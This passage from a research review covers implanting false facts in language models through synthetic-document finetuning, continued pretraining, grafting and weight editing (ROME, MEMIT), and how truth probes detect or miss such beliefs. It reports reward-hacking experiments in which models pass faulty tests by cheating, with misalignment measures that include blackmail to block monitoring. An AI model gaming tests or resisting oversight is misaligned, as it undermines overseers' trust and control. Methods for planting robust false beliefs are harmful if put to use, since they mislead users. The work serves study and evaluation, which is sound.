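Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. The finetuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Most of the experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

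The 24 false facts fall into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts it |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | News in the training data contradicts it |
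| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

The training worked better when the original model assigned a higher probability to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

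The false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly.

### Cakes at 450°F

Slocum and colleagues class the cake fact as egregious. To test whether the finetuned model would use the fact in related tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last question involves baking temperature because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. In a published example, the model based its estimate on 450°F. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and the researchers left out responses too ambiguous to classify.

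Slocum and colleagues also implanted the fact in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and prompted it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. Its reasoning ran to nearly 1,000 tokens and mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on 450°F.

Other challenges weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods more. When the researchers showed finetuned models the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, the models no longer strongly favoured the false ones. Asking a model to find the errors in a text that supported a falsehood also greatly reduced its belief. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that this kind of dependence on context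 comes mostly from a belief's content, not from how the model acquired it.

The internal tests show a similar limit. An ordinary truth probe classified most finetuned falsehoods as true but was less likely to do so for the most egregious ones. A stricter probe detected the egregious falsehoods.

Finetuning on cake documents can also change the hidden states for text unrelated to cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which includes the cake fact among its five false facts, shows that researchers can identify the subject of the training from these changes. Slocum and colleagues found the same when they trained without the marker. They averaged the difference between the finetuned and original models' hidden states over ordinary web text, and many of the words they decoded from this average concerned the implanted fact. Most knowledge stays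 inactive in the weights until it is relevant, so an implanted fact that is active even in unrelated text is unlike an ordinary belief, even if the model asserts it firmly.

### Prompting, weight editing and finetuning under pressure

Slocum and colleagues compared document finetuning with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit edits a model's weights directly to replace one association with another.

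Prompted and finetuned models both used most of the false facts in related tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, partly because it is designed for short associations, such as a new temperature for baking cakes. To implant a whole description, the researchers had to split it into many single-sentence edits, which the model often failed to connect. Making more edits didn't reliably help. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well AlphaEdit implants a simple fact.

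False facts taught by finetuning withstood pressure better than those given in a prompt. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, by 52% to 48%. In reality, 59% voted against it. Given this instruction, the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed.

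In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns. The finetuned models kept most of their false beliefs and often tried to persuade Claude, while the prompted models often gave in. But Claude's arguments could be poor. In the published debate with the finetuned Kansas model, Claude objected that the margin was narrow and that the campaign's message didn't fit the outcome, but never said that the amendment had failed. These objections would give someone with a true belief about a close vote no reason to abandon it.

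Direct evidence was more effective, and belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But when the search returned the false account, the original model changed its answers by a similar amount for most types of fact, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. A model changing its answer after seeing a search result is therefore poor evidence that its belief was shallow.

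To test longer reasoning more widely, the researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and varied how much it thought, up to 1,200 tokens, for instance by telling it to take more steps or to imagine spending a full working day on the question. None of this consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of its reasoning traces, usually to the truth on egregious facts and to the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe, so models that learn to do this could behave differently.

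A finetuned model might also be only pretending to believe a false fact. To check, the researchers told the original model to pretend a false fact was true. It usually answered direct questions as if the fact were true, but its apparent belief fell sharply when they told it to scrutinise its answers. It also abandoned many subtle falsehoods and false news events when a wrong answer would have caused harm, whereas the finetuned models were more likely to keep them.

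When every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, training still implanted all but the egregious falsehoods about as well as it did without the warning. But when the researchers trained a model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend, the false belief disappeared once they removed the prompt. The model had apparently learned to play a role without changing its answers as an assistant. This may also help explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found that training a model to play a historical figure barely changed its truth readings.

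### What an ordinary truth probe reads

For each edited model, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states at layer 35. The training data were 200 true and false answers about the categories of real people, places and organisations, such as whether Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a company. None of the implanted facts were included.

They then applied the probe to 40 multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. They made two copies of each question, one followed by the true answer and the other by the false answer, and read the hidden state at the last token of each copy. They counted a question as showing the implanted belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

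By this measure, both prompting and finetuning made the model represent most of the falsehoods as true. But the model often abandoned the prompted beliefs as soon as someone challenged them. The ordinary probe therefore measures, at best, which answer the model favours in its present context. It does not measure the depth of a belief, and it gives little indication of whether the model will keep its answer when the context changes.

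The problem may be partly where the probe was applied. It read an answer in the model's own turn, where Lampinen and colleagues found that truth readings can follow whichever answer suits the conversation. A system prompt that asserts 450°F makes "450°F" the expected answer. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to doubt recent training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for finetuned ones, and the models' answers showed the same pattern. Running the probe before and after a challenge may therefore measure how deeply a model holds a belief better than running it once.

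### A stricter probe

The ordinary probe tests whether implanted falsehoods resemble true statements more than false ones. Implanted falsehoods could pass this test and still differ from real knowledge in a way another probe could detect. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both. They added 20 topics on which the model had received no extra training. They then trained what they call an adversarial probe on true and false statements from 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic.

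The 20 true implanted facts help distinguish a probe that detects falsehood from one that only detects that the model recently trained on synthetic documents about the topic. A probe that labeled every such topic false would be wrong about these 20 facts.

The strict probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed every falsehood about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. When the researchers removed the true implanted facts from the probe's training data, it detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff but still missed all of those about later events.

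The three earlier events are the best evidence that finetuning can replace a belief, because the model's pretraining data contradicted them. Missing the later events is weaker evidence, because the model had no information about them before finetuning, so its hidden states contained no old belief to detect. The researchers also chose surprising real events, so the false version, in which nothing happened, was often more plausible from the start. Their published list of false events includes, perhaps by mistake, a real attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, and a model whose training data ended earlier would have had little way to tell that it was real.

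When the strict probe missed a false fact, this showed only that a direction learned from the 59 other topics did not separate that fact from real knowledge. A different direction might, so the test does not establish that these facts are "linearly indiscriminable" from real knowledge, as Slocum and colleagues describe them, which would mean that no direction in the hidden states separates the two. The two probes' results are also not directly comparable, because the strict probe read a much smaller model, and the researchers left the web pages out of that model's training to save computation.

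### Detectable does not mean disbelieved

In a summary of their work, Slocum and colleagues treat a high probe error rate as a sign that the model believes the implanted facts, and high accuracy as a sign that its hidden states still encode which facts are false. They are more cautious about the second inference in the full paper, warning that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that a probe can detect, because the probe may be picking up something other than doubt.

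To find out what the strict probe was using, they compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many simpler components, each active on only a few kinds of text. They looked at the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe. Features with a positive alignment push the probe towards "true", and those with a negative alignment push it towards "false".

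| Type of text that activates the feature | Alignment |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| "What if" scenarios that defy physics | −0.26 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |
| True-or-false labels and other classifications | +0.33 |
| Things that are normal or statistically typical | +0.34 |

One would expect features for false claims in a truth probe, but the features for normality and tradition are more suspicious. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and finetuned models often mentioned the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The probe may therefore have caught some falsehoods because their documents presented them as unexpected, and a model can still believe a fact it finds surprising.

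This explanation is incomplete, because the documents about true facts came from the same process. If they contained as many words for surprise, those words could not help the probe separate true facts from false ones. Perhaps the false facts were stranger, and the model detected this by comparing them with what it had learned earlier. The feature for "normalness" would then reflect something close to doubt. The feature for hypothetical scenarios may also reflect doubt, since treating a claim as hypothetical is one way of not believing it. Slocum and colleagues could test this by weakening each feature in turn and checking whether the model held its false beliefs more firmly.

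### Repeated misinformation in continued pretraining

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on new text, some of which will be wrong. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied what happens when such text repeats a falsehood. The researchers wrote true and false versions of 52 simple facts in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts. The false versions said, for example, that the capital of France was Marseille and that the fastest animal was the tiger.

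They measured belief as a preference between the two answers:

preference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.1, its preference for Paris is 1.8. If training changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.3, the preference falls to −1.1, and Churina and colleagues count the belief as flipped.

The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the training examples were false, 27–33% when half were false, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. All the other training examples repeated the right answers to the same questions, so these percentages don't show how much misinformation a normal update could contain without making a model give false answers.

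With entirely false training text, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or at most a million tokens. Churina and colleagues stress that beliefs flipped suddenly after long periods of stability. Counting flips can exaggerate how sudden the change was, because the preference for a single fact could fall steadily from 3 to −3 and appear to change suddenly when it crosses zero. However, the overall rate of wrong answers also rose in steps, which the counting method can't fully explain.

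To locate the change, Churina and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible answers, as the model normally does only at the last layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the preference for the false answer appeared mostly from layer 25 onwards. They then replaced hidden states in the misinformed model with those from the original model. This restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the last few layers. But replacing hidden states so near the end partly copies the original model's output, so it doesn't show that the late layers store the fact.

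The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the less patching helped. The correlation was −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model and −0.58 in the smallest one.

The false beliefs spread beyond the wording of the training examples. Early in training, a model could justify its new answers coherently, such as by explaining that helium has four protons. When asked in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false ones they had been taught. After more than 1,000 steps, the wrong answers remained, but the justifications became repetitive and fragmented. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell sharply. This conflicts with the claim in the study's summary that the misinformation did not degrade overall performance. After that many steps, a wrong answer may reflect damage to the model as well as a false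 belief.

### A belief that failed to guide later learning

Document finetuning was much less effective in a test of how a belief influences later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is checked. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in many other ways, as in the emergent misalignment that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. A known remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit the flaws, but it doesn't start to behave badly in other ways.

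Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect with a belief. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws so that developers could fix them. The model passed behavioural tests for the belief, adapted from Slocum and colleagues, which included indirect tasks and debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably.

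They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Each model's misalignment score was the average of ten measures, such as whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. Without any remedy, scores in separate training runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. After document finetuning they ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, so the intended remedy increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

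In another experiment, documents did affect later learning. Jose and Stastny finetuned the model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way more often on a set of ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that document finetuning can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour.

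The documents may even have strengthened the old link between cheating and danger. One published example opens with a well-known case of reward hacking, in which an AI agent drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. The document describes the case as having felt like a warning, then explains why such behaviour is useful. Thousands of documents like this would mention cheating and danger together, even while presenting cheating as fine.

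It is less clear that the belief itself was shallow. A model might genuinely represent reward hacking as acceptable and still become misaligned, if training strengthened a general habit of exploiting flaws regardless of what the model believed about them. Inoculation prompting counts against this explanation, because similar content did prevent the spread when it was in the prompt. However, a prompt that says the only goal is to pass the tests also gives an instruction, which the documents did not. Jose and Stastny didn't probe the hidden states, so their results don't show whether an internal test would have revealed the problem.

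### Moving a belief between checkpoints

Finetuning an assistant on synthetic documents may also disturb beliefs unrelated to the implanted fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that such models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of "real". Tavoxidine is a made-up name that did not appear in the training documents.

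Their alternative, grafting, trains the adapter on the base model, before any training as an assistant, and then adds the change to the finished assistant:

grafted model = assistant + (finetuned base model − base model)

In one set of experiments, Qwen3-14B was finetuned on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. The original model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. Directly finetuning the assistant raised this to 55%, and grafting raised it to 25%.

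This drift also affects probes. A truth probe trained on the original model separated statements about real and fictional things with an AUROC of 0.84. The same probe scored 0.65 on the directly finetuned models and 0.75 on the grafted ones. The sentence completions and probe readings point to different causes, with fictional things becoming more believable in the completions and real things mostly becoming less believable in the probe readings.

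A general blurring of real and unreal can't fully explain the ordinary probe's results in Slocum and colleagues' study, though it could make an implanted falsehood look true to a probe. They also required the probe to classify the true answer as false, and blurring alone would not reliably reverse the two. Their models probably drifted less because each document started with the marker. When Nutter and colleagues added a similar marker, the directly finetuned model's average belief in made-up things fell from 58.8% to 27.7%.

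They also implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B. The table includes a version of direct finetuning that they stopped early, when the model's belief in the false facts was close to the grafted model's. The last column is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points.

| Version of the model | Belief in the false facts | Capability score | Gap between real and made-up |
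|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Direct finetuning | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Direct finetuning, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Grafting therefore implanted the falsehoods nearly as well with much less damage. In experiments with OLMo-3-32B, an adapter trained before the model became an assistant also worked when reused at every later stage of the model's training, although it usually produced the intended behaviour less strongly than direct finetuning did.

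The transfer shows that at least part of an implanted belief doesn't depend on the exact weights in which the model learned it. It is less certain that a grafted belief is as deep as a directly finetuned one, because the main comparison of false facts matched the models on their answers to open-ended questions. A model that has only been prompted with a false fact can do well on such questions and still abandon the fact when challenged. A fairer comparison would put the grafted model and the one stopped early through the same debates, then apply the strict probe to both.

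## Does editing a model's weights erase the old fact or suppress it?

Weight editing aims to implant a false fact by changing a few weight matrices directly, whereas document finetuning needs thousands of texts. Researchers usually count an edit as successful if the model then gives the new answer, but this doesn't show what happened to the old one. For two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, most of the evidence suggests that the old answer often remains available in the model. Unrelated finetuning can also remove the new answer.

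### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and, in 2023, MEMIT, which can edit thousands of facts at once. Both alter feed-forward blocks, the small neural networks that transform each token's vector within a layer. A block has two weight matrices, and many researchers think of it as a memory. The first turns the incoming vector into a key that identifies the subject of a fact, and the second, W, turns the key into a value that carries information about that subject.

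Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, use the example "Marie Curie discovered", which a model completes with "radium" before the edit and "krypton" after it. The calculation, as Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, describe it, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "Marie Curie" after several different openings, and average the key at the last token of the name. This gives k*.
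2. Adjust the block's output at that token until the model gives "krypton" a high probability after "discovered". A penalty keeps predictions after a neutral prompt, such as "Marie Curie is a", close to what they were. The result is the new value, v*.
3. Change W so that it returns v* when it receives k*.

The third step uses this formula:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C summarises the keys of other text, whose values the edit should not change. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by uᵀk / uᵀk* times the change for k*. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that u equals k*, and Curie's key is (1, 0). The edit then has no effect on a subject with the key (0, 1), but a subject with the key (0.3, 0.9) gets 30% of the change made for Curie's key. ROME edits a single layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several.

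The block in the edited layer no longer produces its old response to Curie's key. It is unclear whether the rest of the model, whose weights are unchanged, still supplies "radium".

The edit acts at the token "Curie", where the model's activations can't depend on later words such as "discovered". The edited block therefore adds the same vector whether the sentence is about what Curie discovered or where she was born. Only later processing can limit the new answer to questions about what she discovered.

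A high probability for "krypton" after an edit is little evidence that the edit weakened "radium", because each word's probability depends on its score relative to the others. Suppose "radium" has a score of 5, "krypton" has a score of 0, and all other words have negligible probability. The probabilities of "radium" and "krypton" are then 0.993 and 0.007. If an edit raises the score for "krypton" to 10, the two probabilities swap, even though the score for "radium" is still 5.

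### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that all edits depend on. They edited three models with false facts from CounterFact, a standard test set for editing, and trained a mask that zeroes some of the weights in an edited matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the false one while removing few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits and trained a single mask to work on all the resulting matrices. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only one of the edited layers.

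They then applied each mask to edits it had not trained on.

| Method and model | Weights set to zero | Original answer preferred to the new one | Same top word as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
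| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases.

Success on unseen edits matters most, because a mask has one setting for every weight in a large matrix and could in principle memorise how to restore the facts it trained on. But if Curie was not among those facts, the mask contains nothing about radium. The information must then come from the remaining weights, so the edit can't have erased it from the whole model. The masks for ROME also worked on ten kinds of fact absent from their training, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA.

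A mask that destroyed the edit and left the model choosing at random between the two answers would restore the original preference about half the time, so 68% is not far above chance. Matching the unedited model's top word is a stricter test because it covers the whole vocabulary, but that word isn't always the original answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045, so it had hardly learned many of these facts.

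Even a perfect restoration might not reach 100%. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that an unedited Llama 2 already preferred the false answer in 20% of their CounterFact cases. So where the mask failed to reverse an edit, the model may never have known the original fact, the edit may have erased it, or it may have been recoverable with a different mask.

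### How the new answer reaches the output

Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each feed-forward block and each attention step added to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited block's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention steps in later layers also added much more to the score. In LLaMA, the extra contribution from attention appeared mainly in layers 19–21. The mask greatly reduced this excess in GPT-2 XL and eliminated it in LLaMA. It hardly changed the contributions of later feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, but in LLaMA it also removed a spike in their contributions in layers 20–22. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit works by drawing excess attention to an amplified signal, which keeps the model from giving the original answer.

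Some increase of this kind is unavoidable, because the edit changes the vector at "Curie" but the model predicts the answer at "discovered", and only attention can carry information from one token to the other. An edit that completely erased radium would also have to act through attention. The study also measured attention's contribution to the answer's score, and a stronger signal could raise that contribution even if the model attended to "Curie" no more than before. The recovery of unseen facts is therefore better evidence for suppression than the attention pattern.

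In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights, although the researchers describe these weights as necessary for editing.

Jeong and colleagues found that models also process edited facts differently from ordinary knowledge. They compared an edited fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, with facts the model already knew that had the same answer, such as that the River Thames flows through London. The probability of "London" rose gradually from layer to layer for the known facts but jumped in the middle layers for the edited one, whose hidden states followed a separate path. This may help explain why models reason poorly with edited facts. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to every direct question but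 scored only 32.4% on questions that required reasoning with it. Adjusting the edits to bring their hidden states closer to those of known facts raised this score to 37.0%, so the separate path explains at most part of the problem.

Researchers can also recover old answers by changing only the input. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (November 2026), Baser, Yeo and colleagues reported that this brought back the unedited model's answer for about 80% of held-out edited facts, across three models and five editing methods. They caution that this doesn't show that the old knowledge is intact in any particular part of the model. The same approach raised the average recall of unedited models from 36% to 55%, so it may work partly by improving recall in general.

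### Negated queries and fact-checks

If an edit gave a model a new belief, the model should use the new answer only where it fits. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine editing methods and four datasets. One edit changes the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and the test prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made edits from negated sentences ("is not English") and tested them with the ordinary question. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited word after MEMIT edits.

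| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98% | 69% | 82% |
| ZsRE | 96% | 87% | 84% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 78% | 6% | 44% |
| MQuAKE | 97% | 60% | 79% |

When Wiki-CounterFact prompts were negated, none of the nine methods made Llama give the edited word more than about 8% of the time. This is a clear exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset.

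The negated prompt is also an ambiguous test of suppression. Darrieux's mother language was French, so a model that still represented the old fact could correctly complete "is not" with "English". The last column is more informative. When the edit made the model complete "is not" with "English", the model usually completed "is" with "English" too. This happens because the changed block adds its vector at "Darrieux", before the model has processed "is" or "is not", so the edit mainly ties the name to a word.

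Liu and colleagues then asked edited models whether the new claim was true. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93% of the time but judged the corresponding statement correctly only 37% of the time. It judged about 14% of statements correctly on Wiki-CounterFact and 15% on MQuAKE. The model usually rejected the new claims when asked about them directly, as one would expect if the old facts were still available. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a larger model from the same family labelled too many statements false in general. Asking the edited model about ordinary true statements would show how much of the result comes from this bias.

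### Edits under later finetuning

Developers often finetune a model after editing it. To test whether edits survive this, Cheng and colleagues finetuned edited models on unrelated material, mainly commonsense reasoning questions. Full finetuning changes all the weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits from ZsRE. AlphaEdit is a later method of the same type as MEMIT, and it did poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth.

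| Model and method | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

The study describes the fall from 93% to 50% as the largest drop, but full finetuning reduced the success rate of the same edits to 24%. In GPT-J, full finetuning removed almost no edits. An edit's stability therefore depends heavily on the model and the kind of finetuning, and the success rate just after editing doesn't predict it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Finetuning can overwrite those directions without affecting the model's performance on its training data.

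Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edited facts were much less stable than facts learned in pretraining, even though the model gave them higher probabilities. They used 50 edited and 100 pretrained facts, all chosen because the original GPT-2 XL clearly favoured the right answer. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answers to the pretrained questions. Finetuning on ordinary web text then removed many more of the edits than of the pretrained facts. The model still answered about 80% of the pretrained questions correctly, the same as just after editing.

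ROME's edits lasted better when the finetuning data consisted of short factual sentences like those used for editing. Wen and Zhang suggest that a fact learned from many different texts is more robust than one inserted through a single phrasing. They also found that edits survived better when finetuning did not change the edited layer. When finetuning changed only the last few layers, edits survived as well as pretrained facts.

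Cheng and colleagues' results for Llama 2 seem to show that leaving the edited layers out of finetuning made little difference. Edit success was 60% after finetuning only the other layers, and their main results give 57% after finetuning every layer with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Their comparison of the two approaches instead gives 91% for finetuning every layer, which would mean that changing fewer layers did more damage. But that figure matches their GPT2-XL result to two decimal places, so the comparison seems to mix up the two models.

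### What replaces an edit that fades

Wen and Zhang found that the old answer usually didn't return as an edit faded, as one might expect it to if the edit had only suppressed the old fact. The original GPT-2 XL completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", and ROME changed this to "Apple". After two rounds of finetuning, the most likely answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google". Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the previous knowledge effectively.

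Their finetuning data may have contributed to this result. To avoid teaching the model anything about the edited facts, they removed all text that contained the original answers. The remaining text named other companies but not Microsoft, which could have kept "Microsoft" from returning even if the model still stored the fact. A weakened edit might also still push the model towards technology companies after it had stopped favouring Apple. Finetuning is in any case a poor way to look for suppressed knowledge, because nothing in it favours the old answer, whereas Holmov and colleagues trained their mask to bring such answers back.

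Cheng and colleagues' examples include both outcomes. One edit changed the origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and finetuning later restored "India". Another changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and finetuning later changed it to London.

Finetuning also made some failed edits succeed. One edit was meant to make a model give "English" as Darrieux's mother tongue. After the batch of edits, the model answered "United States", but after finetuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch had interfered with one another and that finetuning removed the conflict. But they also observe that finetuned models tend to fall back on common words, and "English" is a very common answer to this kind of question. Finetuning an unedited model on the same data would help separate the two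 explanations, because if that model also answered "English", the edit would not be the cause.

### Confidence in an edited fact

Editing raises the probability of the new answer, but it can leave a model underconfident. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. They compared the probability the models gave their answers with the accuracy of those answers, on both the original prompt and a paraphrase. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the edit, even though the edited fact is false.

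They used a signed version of expected calibration error, which subtracts accuracy from confidence without taking the absolute value, so a negative score means underconfidence. Suppose editing raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 90% and its average confidence from 0.38 to 0.65. Its score falls from −0.02 to −0.25, even though its confidence has risen.

On paraphrased prompts, ROME and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt both shifted most models toward underconfidence. This is probably because an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than any other. If a word has a probability of 0.6, the model can give it every time with only 60% confidence. Models also trained on human ratings of their answers tended to be overconfident, which partly offset this shift.

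This is compatible with the high probabilities in the mask study, where ROME gave new answers an average probability of 0.87 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. Even 0.87 would be underconfident if the model gave the new answer 98% of the time. The average probability for LLaMA also rose about eightfold, but only to 0.0002. The prompt's wording also matters, because an edit directly targets the original prompt and affects paraphrases only indirectly.

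### Judging evidence on facts nobody edited

Many edits in a row can also affect how a model treats evidence about other facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on 174 facts that it had known and that no edit had touched. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, gave a genuine update or made a false claim, sometimes with an unsupported appeal to authority. Anand measured the model's preference between the two answers as

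margin = log p(alternative answer) − log p(remembered answer)

A large margin in either direction should indicate high confidence about which source to trust, so a system could act on the clear cases and withhold the rest. This worked less well after editing, when the error rate among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

Two editing methods caused similar damage, which Anand measured as the rise in average error when a system answers its clearest cases first and gradually adds the others.

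| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of similar size to the edits | 62.5% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.102 |

The unedited model also scored 62.75% on MMLU, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the damage from LoRA. LoRA typically made the model more likely to give its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to answer from the passage. In a simulated search that always returned correct, outdated and misleading documents together, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after LoRA and 45% after MEMIT.

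The LoRA edits also nearly tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Random changes that caused a similar rise in perplexity cut MMLU accuracy to 37%, but damaged the model's handling of evidence slightly less than the edits did, so general deterioration doesn't fully explain that damage. It is less clear whether the harm comes from the new facts or from 1,000 rounds of training on single sentences. A control that trained the model towards shuffled, meaningless answers could have separated these two causes, but 1,000 such edits destroyed the model.

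The size of the effect is uncertain as well. In Mistral 7B, it varied more than threefold when only the order of the LoRA edits changed. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, while the usual measure of edit success stayed at 100%.

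## When does a probe measure something other than what its name says?

A probe's accuracy can be as misleading as the success rate of an edit. Researchers name a probe after the labels they train it on. If another label has the same value on every training example, training on either label produces the same probe, and accuracy on similar examples can't show which one the probe has learned. Researchers can tell only by testing the probe on examples where the two labels differ, and it may get the label it is named after wrong on almost all of them.

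### Control tasks

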